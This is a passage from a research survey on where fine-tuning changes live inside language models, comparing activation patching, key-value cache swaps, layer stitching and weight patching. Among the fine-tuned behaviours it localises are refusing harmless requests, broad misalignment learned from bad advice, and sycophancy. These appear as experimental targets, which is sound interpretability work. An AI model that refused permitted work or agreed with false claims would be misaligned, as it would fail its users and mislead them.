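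They also describe a made-up model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when it receives both words. Noising identifies both words, the head and the neuron as necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Patching in the neuron's clean output restores "Prize" even though the head and the words remain corrupted, because the neuron computed that output in a run where they were intact. A patch in a late layer can therefore be sufficient simply because it contains the results of the layers below it.

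Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, introduce a third kind of gate, in which the parts' contributions add up. Either noising or denoising alone can find all of its parts. By their analysis, noising can't recover a complete OR gate and denoising can't recover a complete AND gate, so they combine the two methods. In their experiments, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often linked paths for different functions that the task required.

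Redundant causes are an old problem in philosophy. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. If either child had not thrown, the bottle would still have shattered, so a test that removes one rock at a time suggests that neither rock broke it. Mueller recommends treating a component as a cause if removing it weakens the behaviour or if activating it produces the behaviour. But even this can miss causes that only work in combination, and testing every combination is impractical. As of 2024, according to Mueller, it was unclear whether large language models contained this kind of redundancy. The effects of overlapping causes in neural networks more often add up, so removing one cause has at least some effect.

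Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, have since found something close to both toy circuits. They fine-tuned four language models on invented facts about which actors had appeared together in films, then ran the original models with the fine-tuned weights at chosen token positions only. (This transfers weights rather than activations, but the two tests work the same way.) When a sentence named one actor and the model had to fill in the co-star, fine-tuned weights at either the actor's name or the last token were sometimes enough. In other cases the model needed both, and using both usually worked better than using one. With fine-tuned weights everywhere except these two positions, the correct name was almost never among the five most likely tokens, so the pair was necessary even where neither position was necessary individually.

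### When researchers patch in only one direction

Many studies of model pairs test only sufficiency or only necessity. Prakash and colleagues copied attention heads from fine-tuned models into the original model, which tests sufficiency. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, patched in the other direction. They fine-tuned models under one of 15 system prompts (instructions placed before the user's message) to adopt habits such as mentioning goblins in every answer. Some habits appeared only under the system prompt used in training, while others also appeared under unrelated system prompts.

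To find out what the habits depended on, Zhao and colleagues reset the fine-tuned model's activations to the original model's values, one layer at a time. They reset activations either at the system prompt and the template tokens that open the user's turn, or at the template tokens that open the assistant's turn. For models whose goblin habit stayed confined, resetting the earlier positions greatly reduced goblin mentions, and resetting the later ones had little effect. The model trained as "a helpful assistant", whose habit had spread widely, showed the opposite pattern.

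This is good evidence that the two kinds of habit rely on different positions. It can't show whether the fine-tuned activations at those positions would make the original model talk about goblins, because they might only work with later layers that fine-tuning also changed.

### Swapping the key-value cache in both directions

Loos and Eberle ran both tests on the same fine-tuned models. They worked with three instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned each one separately on 12 tasks with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights frozen and trains small matrices alongside them. The tasks fall into three classes:

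- Conventions: always answering in German, writing only in lowercase, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when the prompt asks for just the final number.
- Dispositions: broadly misaligned behaviour, learned from bad medical, financial or sports advice (three separate tasks), and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with false claims.
- Capabilities: extracting shipping records into JSON (a structured data format) in a house style, parsing sentences into labelled trees, and transcribing Georgian and Hungarian words into phonetic symbols.

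For every task, the base model generated replies from the fine-tuned model's key-value cache, and the fine-tuned model did the same from the base model's cache. The swap had three levels. At the lowest, the donor supplied the keys and values for all of the prompt except the last token, which the receiver processed itself before generating the reply. At the middle level, the donor supplied them for the whole prompt, but the receiver still chose the first word of the answer. At the highest, the donor's keys and values also replaced the receiver's after each new token, so the receiver computed every prediction with its own weights but read only the donor's keys and values for the answer so far.

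This design suits the two tests unusually well, because the cache and the weights that generate the answer together account for the whole difference between the models. If the fine-tuned model keeps a behaviour with the base model's cache, then the fine-tuned weights suffice during generation. Each behaviour therefore falls into one of four cells:

| | Fine-tuned model relies on its cache | Fine-tuned model does not rely on its cache |
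|---|---|---|
| Cache is sufficient in the base model | German, lowercase, refusal, misalignment, sycophancy; step-by-step reasoning on Qwen | Step-by-step reasoning on Llama |
| Cache is not sufficient in the base model | Misalignment on Qwen, if the patch leaves out the last prompt token | JSON extraction, sentence parsing, Georgian and Hungarian transcription |

Most conventions and dispositions are in the top left cell, and all capabilities are in the bottom right. The other two cells correspond to the toy circuits. In the top right, the cache and weights are redundant, and in the bottom left, both are necessary.

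The results measure how often each behaviour appears in freely generated text, with 20 replies to each of 43 to 150 prompts, so they avoid the problems with teacher forcing. They are less clear-cut than the table. On Qwen2.5, the model that Loos and Eberle trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, and the base model never did. Patching in the fine-tuned cache at full coverage raised the base model's rate to 4.8%, two thirds of the fine-tuned model's rate. The lowercase habit on Qwen2.5 levelled off at about 48% in the base model, and patching in the other direction also shifted it only partway. This looks more like contributions that add up than like either toy circuit.

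The only entry in the top right cell is weak evidence of redundancy. The base version of Llama already reasons step by step fairly often even when instructed not to, so some of the step-by-step reasoning that remains after the removal may never have depended on fine-tuning.

The fine-tuned models mostly kept the capabilities when they read the base model's cache for the prompt, but JSON extraction and parsing got worse at full coverage. In parsing, between 17% and 41% of the replies collapsed into repetition. A drop in a success rate can mean that the patch removed the ability or that it broke the model's output, and in parsing the drop was at least partly due to broken output. Elsewhere, patching rarely harmed coherence.

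Loos and Eberle's experiment measures what ordinary fine-tuning happens to store in the cache, so it does not show that a cache cannot carry a capability. They note that caches trained for the purpose have matched fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

### Extending the patch one token at a time

Loos and Eberle also extended the patch token by token to find out which positions mattered. To do this efficiently, they used teacher forcing on replies written by the donor and compared the receiver's next-token predictions with those of both unpatched models. With the donor's cache in place for the first k positions, the score is

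s(k) = D(base) / ( D(base) + D(fine-tuned) )

where each D is the average KL divergence from the patched run's predictions to those of the named model. The score is 0 if the predictions match the base model's and 1 if they match the fine-tuned model's. The calculation leaves out tokens so unlikely in the patched run that it would never sample them.

The proximity score is a ratio based on the divergences from both models, whereas the fraction of the KL gap closed uses only the divergence from the chat model. Loos and Eberle warn that the score also changes when the patched run moves away from both models. Suppose an unpatched run has a divergence of 0.2 from the base model and 1.8 from the fine-tuned one, which gives a score of 0.10. If a damaging patch adds 2.0 to both, the score rises to 2.2/6.0, or 0.37, even though the divergence from the fine-tuned model has more than doubled to 3.8.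 The fraction of the KL gap closed would be −111%. A rising proximity score is therefore convincing only if the divergence from the fine-tuned model also falls or the generated text changes in the expected way. In Loos and Eberle's study, the scores generally agreed with the behaviour in generated replies.

For German and several other behaviours on Qwen2.5, proximity to the fine-tuned model rose quickly within the system prompt, especially at template tokens and at the model's own name. The user's message added little, but the template tokens just before the answer added a further shift, moderate for most conventions and large for the dispositions.

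The system prompt comes before the user's question, so the keys and values stored there can't depend on the question. Part of the German habit is therefore in place before the model processes the question.

In Qwen3.5, which ran without a system prompt, the template tokens after the user's message produced nearly all of the shift. When the fine-tuned cache extended only through the end of the user's message, the base model scored just 0.02 to 0.17 on conventions and dispositions. Most of Qwen3.5's layers store a fixed-size summary of the text instead of a conventional cache, so the pattern doesn't seem specific to one kind of attention.

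The influential tokens were the same in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning can store a behaviour at positions the model always encounters, where it influences the whole answer. This fits Minder and colleagues' earlier finding that chat activations at template tokens alone closed much of the KL gap. It also explains why misalignment on Qwen changed cells when the patch included one more token.

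### The cells depend on how the model was trained

The main experiments used a single, fairly low learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. In an appendix, Loos and Eberle varied the learning rate for the German habit on Qwen2.5 and also tried full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. The table shows how often the models replied in German when the patch left out the last prompt token. The LoRA rows share one range in the middle column because the frequency of German replies stayed within that range at every learning rate.

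| Training | Base model with fine-tuned cache | Fine-tuned model with base cache |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 1 × 10⁻⁵ (main experiments) | 78–97% | About 0% |
| LoRA, 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 78–97% | 64% |
| LoRA, 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 78–97% | 86% |
| Full fine-tuning, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 72% | 92% |
| Full fine-tuning, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 21% | 97% |

In the first row, the cache is both sufficient and necessary. At higher learning rates, the fine-tuned weights can also produce German without the cache, so the two become redundant. In the last row, the weights are sufficient and the cache mostly isn't. All of these models reply in German without patching, so a user could not tell them apart by that habit. A statement like "the German habit is in the cache" is therefore about a particular training run, and doesn't follow from the behaviour, even when combined with the model.

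Misalignment changed differently. With full fine-tuning at 1 × 10⁻⁵, the base model gave at most 1% misaligned answers when it used the fine-tuned model's prompt cache, and the fine-tuned model gave at most 2% when it used the base model's. The unpatched fine-tuned models gave 5% to 8%. Misalignment therefore mostly required both the fine-tuned cache and the fine-tuned weights, although partial effects are hard to measure at such low rates. JSON extraction stayed in its original cell.

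It is unclear how much of this carries over to chat training. The instruction-tuned "base" models can produce many of the behaviours, including all the conventions, when explicitly prompted to. Loos and Eberle suspect that the fine-tuned cache mostly activates abilities the base model already has. A model fresh from pretraining may lack some of the abilities a chat model's cache would need to activate. Chat training also uses much more varied data than these narrow tasks, and the shifts in the table give little reason to expect the same cells in chat training.

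### What adding chat latents leaves untested

The hybrid runs of Minder and colleagues test whether chat latents added to base activations are sufficient, given chat reading layers, to bring the next-token predictions closer to the chat model's. By that measure, the more chat-specific latents are partly sufficient. Whether the chat model needs them is a separate question. To answer it, one would start from the chat activation and reset the chosen latents to their base contributions:

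chat activation − Σ over j in S of fⱼ · ( dⱼ(chat) − dⱼ(base) )

The chat layers would then take this activation as input, and the divergence from the unpatched chat model would measure how much the predictions depended on the latents in S.

This run already exists for the complete set of latents. Resetting all of them leaves the base model's reconstruction plus the chat model's reconstruction error, which is exactly the Error condition, so that condition also tests the necessity of everything the crosscoder captured. Over full responses, the Error condition closed about 60% of the KL gap, which means resetting all the latents reopened only about 40%. On the early tokens, it did far worse than patching in the reconstruction, so predictions at the start of a response seem to depend much more on what the crosscoder captured. With the difference autoencoder of Dumas and colleagues, the error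 closed only 30% of the gap, and removing what the autoencoder captured therefore reopened 70%. Its latents thus look more necessary as a group, as well as more sufficient.

These results don't show that the chat-only latents are necessary, because the Error condition resets them together with tens of thousands of others. The template patch also leaves necessity untested. A test of necessity would put base activations at the template tokens and keep the chat model's activations everywhere else.

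Researchers might well find small effects if they ran the missing test on individual latents. For example, if a request activates two of the crosscoder's refusal latents, the chat model may still refuse after one is reset. Researchers would therefore have to reset related latents together as well as individually. Even then, later layers might compensate for part of the loss, so a small effect would not prove that the chat model does not use those latents.

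## Where a difference is carried and where it is computed

An activation is a running total of everything the layers below have added. If copying a chat activation at layer 20 makes the base model refuse harmful requests, then that activation carries the difference between the two models. The changed weights that produced the difference may be in layer 20, in layer 3, or in several layers between them.

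Suppose chat training changed only one neuron, in layer 3, so that it now responds to harmful requests. An attention head in layer 12, which training did not change, copies this response from the user's message to the last position, and later layers turn it into a refusal. Copying the head's output from the chat model into the base model makes the base model refuse. Copying the last position's activation at layer 12 or any later layer has the same effect, even though the two models have identical weights in all of these layers.

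Repeating the patch at every layer helps locate where the difference is computed, but only if the patch covers all positions. In the example, a patch of every position starts to work at layer 3. A patch of the last position alone starts to work at layer 12, because until then the information is still at the positions of the user's message. Someone who patched only the last position would place the computation nine layers too high.

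Nief and colleagues give a similar reason for distrusting activation patches for locating new knowledge. In an early layer, a patch at the last position can overwrite information that attention would have used to select what it fetches from earlier positions. In a late layer, it can overwrite what attention has already fetched. The result therefore doesn't show whether a component computes information or only carries it.

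### Stitching models that judge authorship

Laubrock tried to locate a training difference by depth and position. The task was to judge whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. Six base models and their post-trained versions were given the same plain prompt, which contained the text and the question and ended with "Antwort:" ("Answer:"). Each text's score was the log-probability of "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human), averaged over both orders of the options.

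The measure of performance was sensitivity, written d′:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, and z converts this probability into a position on the standard normal curve. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a d′ of 0. At a d′ of +0.43, the AI text scores higher in about 62% of pairs. At −0.50, it scores higher in only 36%, so the model tends to score human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. d′ is useful here because many of the models gave the same answer to nearly every text, and a general bias toward "human" lowers every score equally without changing d′.

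The models' activations contained the information they needed. Simple classifiers trained on those activations separated AI from human texts well in every model, but the answers made little use of it, and post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average. For three of the base models, the developers had released checkpoints from each training stage. On summaries of textbook chapters, two of these models, Apertus 1.5 8B and OLMo 2 7B, declined during supervised fine-tuning. Laubrock therefore stitched their base and fine-tuned checkpoints together, with these results:

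| Lower layers | Upper layers | Apertus d′ | OLMo 2 d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | +0.43 | −0.12 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Fine-tuned (first 8 in Apertus, first 6 in OLMo 2) | Base | −0.50 | −0.48 |
| Base (first 8 in Apertus, first 16 in OLMo 2) | Fine-tuned | +0.59 | −0.01 |

Both models have 32 layers. A few fine-tuned layers at the bottom were enough to remove the base model's sensitivity in Apertus and to reproduce the full decline in OLMo 2. Fine-tuning therefore changed more than the final step from information to answer, because a change to that step alone would have made the score depend on the upper layers. With finer steps, the change built up gradually, over layers 3 to 8 in Apertus and layers 1 to 14 in OLMo 2.

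Laubrock also swapped only the attention blocks or only the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately and contain the neurons. In the first eight layers of the fine-tuned Apertus, base attention blocks raised d′ from −0.04 to +0.17, base feed-forward blocks raised it to +0.18, and the two together raised it to +0.59. In OLMo 2, base feed-forward blocks in the first 16 layers accounted for nearly all of the effect.

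Results on a second set of texts, chat messages cut to 25 words, only partly supported locating the difference in the early layers. Replacing the first eight layers of the fine-tuned Apertus with base layers again returned its score to the base level. But putting the first eight fine-tuned layers into the base model barely changed the score, and it took the first 16 to reproduce the effect of fine-tuning. OLMo 2 behaved similarly, although fine-tuning had improved its judgements of these messages.

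A stitch swaps whole layers of weights, so it gives more evidence about the source than a patch at a few positions does. Still, Laubrock concludes only that the early weights are enough to carry the difference into a network whose other weights come from a different model, and doesn't claim that those early layers compute it. They might, for instance, add a cue that the unchanged upper layers then use to evaluate the text.

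### Hybrids that score outside the range of both parents

The Apertus hybrid's score of −0.50 is odd because it falls outside the range between the base model (+0.43) and the fine-tuned model (−0.04). Its drop from the base model's score is about twice the drop from fine-tuning. The hybrid also put only 39% of its probability on the two answer words, compared with 68% for the base model and 83% for the fine-tuned one. Even stranger, a hybrid with a single fine-tuned layer under 31 base layers scored +0.73, higher than either original model, although fine-tuning lowers the score.

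Laubrock tested 18 hybrids of each model on the textbook summaries. Six Apertus hybrids scored reliably outside the range of their parents' scores, by up to 0.46, and four OLMo 2 hybrids did so by up to 0.15. All the hybrids still predicted ordinary text well, so they were not obviously broken. The out-of-range scores may have occurred because the upper layers received activations unlike any in their own model.

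Laubrock tested whether stitching disturbs judgements in general by repeating it on a task that fine-tuning had hardly affected, judging whether factual statements are true. None of 14 Apertus hybrids and one of 14 OLMo 2 hybrids fell reliably outside the range, and the largest deviation was 0.08. Stitching therefore does not disturb every judgement.

The comparison with factual statements doesn't show that the odd scores are specific to judgements that fine-tuning changed. Laubrock explains that the models were far from chance on those statements (d′ between 1.37 and 1.78) and put high probability on the answer words, but were close to chance on the textbook summaries, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts. The right control would be a near-chance judgement that fine-tuning did not change, and Laubrock did not run one.

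The hybrids that stay within range are therefore better evidence of where the change is located. Six fine-tuned layers gave OLMo 2 a score of −0.48, almost the same as the fine-tuned model's. The reverse stitch in Apertus is also reasonably clean, because its score of +0.59 has a confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.80, which includes the base model's score. The score of −0.50 shows that early fine-tuned layers can ruin the base model's judgement, but they damage it more than fine-tuning did.

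Some experiments can subtract the disturbance. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) crosses a checkpoint taken after supervised fine-tuning with the fully trained one, on arithmetic problems in which a digit depends on a carry. The donor's activations come either from a matched problem with the opposite carry or from the very problem the receiver is solving. The measured effect is

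Δ = m(opposite carry) − m(same input)

where m is the receiver's log-probability for the digit that the opposite carry would require, minus its log-probability for the correct digit. Whatever the crossing does to m regardless of the carry should largely cancel out. On 15 problem pairs, the results did not support a simple account in which the later training adds an easily isolated carry variable that only matching checkpoints can use.

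This control works because the question is about the carry. Laubrock studies the difference between the checkpoints themselves, so subtracting the effect of patching from one to the other would also subtract that difference.

### Which positions carry the difference

Laubrock next exchanged activations between the base and fine-tuned checkpoints at selected positions. The table gives d′ on the textbook summaries after exchanges at layer 16, halfway through the model. For OLMo 2, the text column gives the range over 12 layers spanning layers 2 to 32.

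| Receiver | Unpatched | Donor's activations at the text | Donor's activations after the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus base | +0.43 | +0.43 | −0.42 |
| Apertus fine-tuned | −0.04 | −0.11 | +0.41 |
| OLMo 2 base | −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.05 | −0.61 |
| OLMo 2 fine-tuned | −0.50 | −0.61 to −0.44 | +0.04 |

The positions after the text contain the question, the request for a one-word answer and the answer cue. Exchanging the internals at these positions between the checkpoints transferred the whole difference in both directions, and in one case considerably more than the whole. Exchanging the internals at the positions of the text transferred none of it. The results were the same for the chat messages, including in OLMo 2, where the transferred difference was an improvement.

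Minder and colleagues' template patch and Loos and Eberle's cache patches also suggested that tokens outside the user's text matter. Laubrock's prompts had no chat template, which suggests that the tokens that matter are those where the prompt poses the task, whether they are special tokens or ordinary words.

This is compatible with the stitches, which place the changed weights in the early layers, because the exchange shows where the results of those weights have ended up by layer 16. Changed weights in layers 3 to 8 can affect what the question positions collect from the text, and the result then stays at those positions for the rest of the run.

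The same reasoning limits what the negative result for the text can show. By layer 16, the question positions have already attended to the receiver's own version of the text in every earlier layer, so replacing the text then may be too late.

Exchanges at lower layers support this for Apertus. Replacing the base model's activations at the text with the fine-tuned model's removed 22% to 46% of the difference at layers 2 to 12. The reverse exchange transferred 30% to 64% of the difference at layers 4 to 12 and none from layer 14 upward. In OLMo 2, exchanging activations at the text had no effect at any layer. In both models, the instruction before the text, which already mentions humans and AI, carried part of the difference in the lower layers.

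The results were less clear when the question came before the text. At layer 16, the text still carried only 3% to 22% of the difference. The answer cue transferred all of it in one of four cases and just under half in the other three. The effects of exchanging each group of positions separately did not add up to the effect of exchanging them all together.

### A difference that moves as the layers go by

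Fine-tuning helped when Laubrock ran the same experiments on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Classifiers could tell from the base models' activations whether each statement was true, but the Apertus base model ranked true statements below false ones (d′ of −0.88), and the OLMo 2 base model scored only 0.80. Supervised fine-tuning raised d′ to 4.54, the maximum, for Apertus and to 3.36 for OLMo 2.

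In the stitching experiments, most of this repair came from the middle layers, roughly 9 to 16. In OLMo 2, the positions that carried the repair changed with depth. The table gives the share of the repair gained by copying the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model at one layer and one group of positions.

| Layer | At the statement | After the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
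| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

From layer 20 upward, patching the statement transferred nothing, while patching the last position alone transferred about 89%. A researcher who patched only at layer 12 would conclude that fine-tuning had changed how the model represents the statement, while one who patched only at layer 20 would conclude that it had changed the last step before the answer. Both would be seeing effects of the same training at different stages of the forward pass.

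The sweep favors the first conclusion for OLMo 2. Most of the repair was already in the new statement activations at layer 12, because the base model's upper layers could use them without retraining. This was also true when the statement came before the question, and so was processed before the task appeared.

The location differed in other models. In Apertus, the statement never transferred more than 23%, while the few tokens after it transferred 96% at layer 10. In Gemma 3 12B, the instruction and question before the statement carried 90% a third of the way through the layers. That figure is less reliable because the base model put only about a quarter of its probability on the answer words. A third task, spotting fake hotel reviews, gave no clear location, perhaps because post-training had changed the scores so little.

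In all four models in the negation study, the positions after the statement carried the repair from about the middle of the network onward. Laubrock notes that patching these positions at a given layer also transfers everything they have gathered from the statement in earlier layers. Exchanging the statement's activations at every layer up to a given depth would separate the statement's contribution from that of the later positions, but Laubrock did not run this test.

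### Swapping weights to find the source

The alternative is to copy weights and let the receiving model compute its own activations. In the layer-3 neuron example, giving the base model the chat model's attention head weights changes nothing, because both models have the same weights there. Giving it the neuron's weights makes it refuse. An activation patch copies a component's output, including the effects of any changed components before it. A weight patch keeps the base model's input to the component and changes only what the component does with it.

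*Weight Patching* applies this idea to three pairs of base and instruction-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. The experimenters replaced the weights of one attention head or one neuron at a time. For a head, they swapped the weights that form its queries and the weights that write its output. They left out the key and value weights because several heads share them in newer models. For a neuron, they swapped all the weights that determine when it is active and what it adds to the residual stream.

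The behaviours were six formatting instructions, such as writing in capitals or avoiding commas. A single next-token prediction says little about whether a model will keep to such an instruction over a long reply, so the experimenters scored patches by an internal signal. They averaged the difference between the instruction-tuned model's activations with and without the instruction, at a layer chosen in the middle or upper part of the network. This gave a direction that, when they added it to the base model, partly restored the behaviour. The score is

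share recovered = (similarity after patch − similarity in base) / (similarity in chat − similarity in base)

where similarity measures how closely the activation at that layer points in this direction. They scored activation patches in the same way, so the two methods can be compared directly.

For the capitals instruction in the 3-billion-parameter model, activation patching mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mainly identified neurons in the early layers. Disabling a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. These results are what we would expect if the heads carried the difference and the neurons were closer to its source.

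A further analysis traced the neurons whose weight changes fed into the 20 highest-ranked heads. In this model, weight patching had also directly found about 35% of these neurons on average, so the two lists plausibly belong to one chain. Transplanting only the top 5% of heads and neurons restored a substantial part of the base model's instruction following, and the components chosen by weight patching consistently did better than those chosen by activation patching.

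Nief and colleagues also limited their weight swaps to particular components. To separate learning the facts from practicing the task, they compared a model trained on the tested facts with one trained on texts of the same form that left those facts out. At the last token, they traced recall partly to task-specific changes in attention and partly to fact-specific changes in the feed-forward blocks of the final layers. So although the source was early for formatting instructions, it can also be late, as it was for this route to newly learned facts.

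### Do weight swaps escape the same doubts?

Weight swaps remove one doubt, because a component whose weights didn't change can no longer be credited with a result it only passes on. But a base model with some chat weights is still a hybrid, and the out-of-range scores show that this matters. The Apertus hybrid that scored −0.50 was made by stitching, which swaps whole blocks of weights. Replacing a single neuron disturbs the model much less, but the same objection applies when the experimenter transplants thousands of neurons.

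The word "source" also needs qualifying, because *Weight Patching* defines it relative to the pair of models and to the size of the pieces swapped. The method finds changed weights that help to produce the signal, but it can't find the machinery that both models share, even if that machinery does most of the computation. For example, training might change one early neuron that switches on an ability the base model already had, and the method would then attribute the whole ability to that neuron.

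The findings cover only the six instructions for which the experimenters could extract a reliable direction. Testing every neuron exactly takes about 20 days of computation for the largest model, so they ranked most neurons by a gradient-based estimate that takes seconds. In the smallest model, 80% of the top 1,000 neurons by this estimate were also in the exact top 1,000, but the overlap was only 53% and 49% in the two larger models. The broad contrast between early neurons and middle heads is therefore better supported than the identity of any particular neuron in the larger models.

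A more basic difficulty is that the swapped component receives the base model's activations. A changed neuron that works only together with another one below it, like the cooperating parts in the refusal example, scores zero when transplanted alone. The capitals task shows hints of such cooperation, since disabling a small group of early neurons could make performance collapse although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. So a low score for a single component can't rule it out as part of the source. Testing this requires varying the layers below it as well, as Zhou does by checking whether late-layer changes still work on activations from the base model.

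## When the effect of a patch depends on the layers that read it

A changed component may have a different effect on chat activations than on base activations. Researchers can measure the difference by splitting both models at the same layer and running all four combinations of lower and upper layers.

### Four combinations and a difference of differences

Suppose the output is a score for how strongly a run favors beginning an answer, and the four combinations score as follows:

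| | Base upper layers | Chat upper layers |
|---|---|---|
| Base lower layers | 0 | 1 |
| Chat lower layers | 1 | 4 |

The runs that score 0 and 4 are the unmodified models, and the other two are hybrids. Swapping in the chat model's upper layers adds 1 to the score if the lower layers are base, and 3 if they are chat. The interaction is the difference between these two differences. With Y(lower, upper) as the score,

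interaction = [ Y(chat, chat) − Y(chat, base) ] − [ Y(base, chat) − Y(base, base) ]

which is 3 − 1 = 2. Comparing the two effects of swapping the lower layers gives the same number.

The share of the total change of 4 that is due to the lower layers has no single value unless the interaction is zero. Swapping the lower layers first adds 1, or 25% of the change, while swapping them last adds 3, or 75%. Averaging the two orders gives 50%, but this divides the interaction equally between the halves, and the four runs give no reason to prefer an equal division over any other.

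The interaction is positive when two parts cooperate and negative when they are redundant. It equals the loss from removing a part from the chat model (a test of necessity) minus the gain from installing it in the base model (a test of sufficiency). In the earlier refusal example, installing the patch raised the refusal rate by 72 percentage points and removing it lowered the rate by 9, so the interaction was −63 points.

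The size of the interaction depends on the scale of measurement. If the four scores are logit differences between two tokens, the corresponding probabilities are 0.50, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.98. On the probability scale, the chat upper layers add 0.23 to a run with base lower layers and 0.25 to one with chat lower layers, so the interaction almost disappears. This dependence on scale is also one reason KL fractions don't add up to 100%. An interaction is more informative when the two effects have opposite signs, because a change of scale that preserves the order of the scores can't turn a gain into a loss.

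### What the chat model's upper layers add

Zhou (2026), in *Instruction Tuning Changes How Upstream State Conditions Late Readout*, ran all four combinations on five base models and their instruction-tuned versions, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Both models in a pair continue the same prompt, generating their most likely token at each step, until their tokens first differ, so the text before that point is identical. For example, in answering "What causes the seasons?", the OLMo 2 base model generates "axis" at the first difference, while its chat version generates "tilt".

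At this position, every run gets a logit margin:

Y = logit(the chat model's token) − logit(the base model's token)

The upper layers start about 60% of the way through the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, they are the last 13. The patch replaces the activations entering the first upper layer at every position. All four runs use the chat model's final step to convert their last activation into logits, so a difference in that step cannot explain the result. Using the base model's final step instead barely changes the numbers.

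The main experiment used 600 prompts. Half were conversational, and the rest tested formatting and safety. The table shows how much the margin rose when chat upper layers replaced base ones, averaged over the five pairs.

| Lower layers | Gain from the chat model's upper layers |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.759 logits |
| Chat | 2.439 logits |
| Interaction | 1.680 logits |

The chat model's upper layers push the base model's activations toward the chat model's token, but about two thirds of their effect in the chat model depends on the chat model's lower layers. This interaction between upper and lower layers was positive in all five pairs, ranging from 1.25 logits in Llama to 2.53 in Mistral 7B. An interaction of 1.68 logits multiplies the odds of the chat token over the base token by about 5.4.

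Zhou also gives the total change in margin between the unmodified models, 4.991 logits. The upper layers therefore account for 15% of the change if swapped first and 49% if swapped last, while the lower layers account for 51% if swapped first and 85% if swapped last. Depending on which hybrid they ran, someone who ran only one could report that the upper layers matter little or that they matter about as much as the lower ones. Either report would be accurate for the hybrid tested.

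On a second set of prompts, mostly knowledge questions and mathematical word problems, the chat upper layers lowered the margin by 1.18 logits on base activations. The interaction was 1.81 logits, so on chat activations the same layers raised the margin by about 0.64. On average, the same weights shift the output toward the base model's token in the hybrid and toward the chat model's token in the chat model itself, a reversal that is hard to attribute to the scale.

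Other stitching experiments show a similar dependence. When Laubrock tested stitched versions of Apertus on short chat messages, the first eight layers accounted for 92% of fine-tuning's effect if swapped last, but almost none if swapped first. Sharma and Trivedi found that some behaviours need many more fine-tuned layers to install than to remove.

Negative interactions occur too. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) examines models trained to stop following misleading hints about a question's answer. The experimenters put the trained attention weights into the original model one block of layers at a time and measured what fraction of the corrected answers each block reproduced. They warn that these fractions can't be added together, because two blocks can each reproduce most of the same correction.

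### The same base model after different training

Zhou's most informative comparison covers five models fine-tuned from the Llama 3.1 8B base. One of them, OpenMath2, was fine-tuned on mathematics. The others, Meta's Instruct model and three successive checkpoints of the open model Tülu 3, follow general instructions. The table gives the gain in margin from each fine-tuned model's upper layers, first on base activations and then on that model's own.

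| Fine-tuned model | Prompts | On base activations | On its own activations | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | Math | 3.430 | 3.275 | −0.154 |
| OpenMath2 | Instructions and formatting | 1.411 | 1.052 | −0.358 |
| Llama Instruct | Instructions and formatting | 1.018 | 2.070 | 1.053 |
| Tülu 3, supervised fine-tuning | Instructions and formatting | 0.608 | 0.895 | 0.287 |
| Tülu 3, preference training | Instructions and formatting | 1.065 | 2.196 | 1.131 |
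| Tülu 3, final | Instructions and formatting | 1.041 | 2.407 | 1.365 |

The upper layers of OpenMath2 and of the final Tülu 3 both have large effects when measured only inside their own models. When they read base activations instead, OpenMath2's upper layers lose none of their effect on math prompts, while Tülu 3's lose more than half of theirs on instruction prompts. The four instruction-following models also had a positive interaction on math prompts, averaging 1.670 logits, so the choice of prompts doesn't explain the contrast.

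Zhou suggests that when a model follows instructions, its lower layers must identify what kind of response the prompt calls for before its upper layers can use their new abilities. Mathematical training may instead improve how the upper layers use computations the base model was already doing. This fits the table, but the experiments don't test it directly.

The Tülu rows suggest that the dependence grows during training. Zhou checked this by scoring every checkpoint on the same positions and pairs of tokens. After supervised fine-tuning, the interaction was 29% of its final size in Tülu 3 and 40% in OLMo 2. After preference training, it was about 84% in both. Each checkpoint contains the effects of all earlier stages, so these figures can't show that preference training would produce the interaction on its own.

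As a further control, Zhou continued training the Llama base model on computer code and, separately, on biomedical text. On the main prompts, the interaction was −0.002 logits for the code model and 0.018 for the biomedical model, though the biomedical model showed an interaction of 0.283 on biomedical prompts. These are weaker controls than OpenMath2 because the added training improved prediction in each domain by only about 5%, and so may have changed the model too little to produce a large interaction. OpenMath2's upper layers have a larger effect on math prompts than any chat model's upper layers have on instruction prompts, but OpenMath2 still shows no sign of a positive interaction.

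The effect of information passed from one model to another doesn't always depend so much on which model reads it. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, three checkpoints of OLMo 3 solved addition problems after reading one another's written reasoning. Reasoning from the final checkpoint gave higher accuracy whichever checkpoint read it, and all three did about equally well with the same text. Patching differs because the checkpoints have learned to read text but not one another's activations.

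### What the upper layers need from the lower ones

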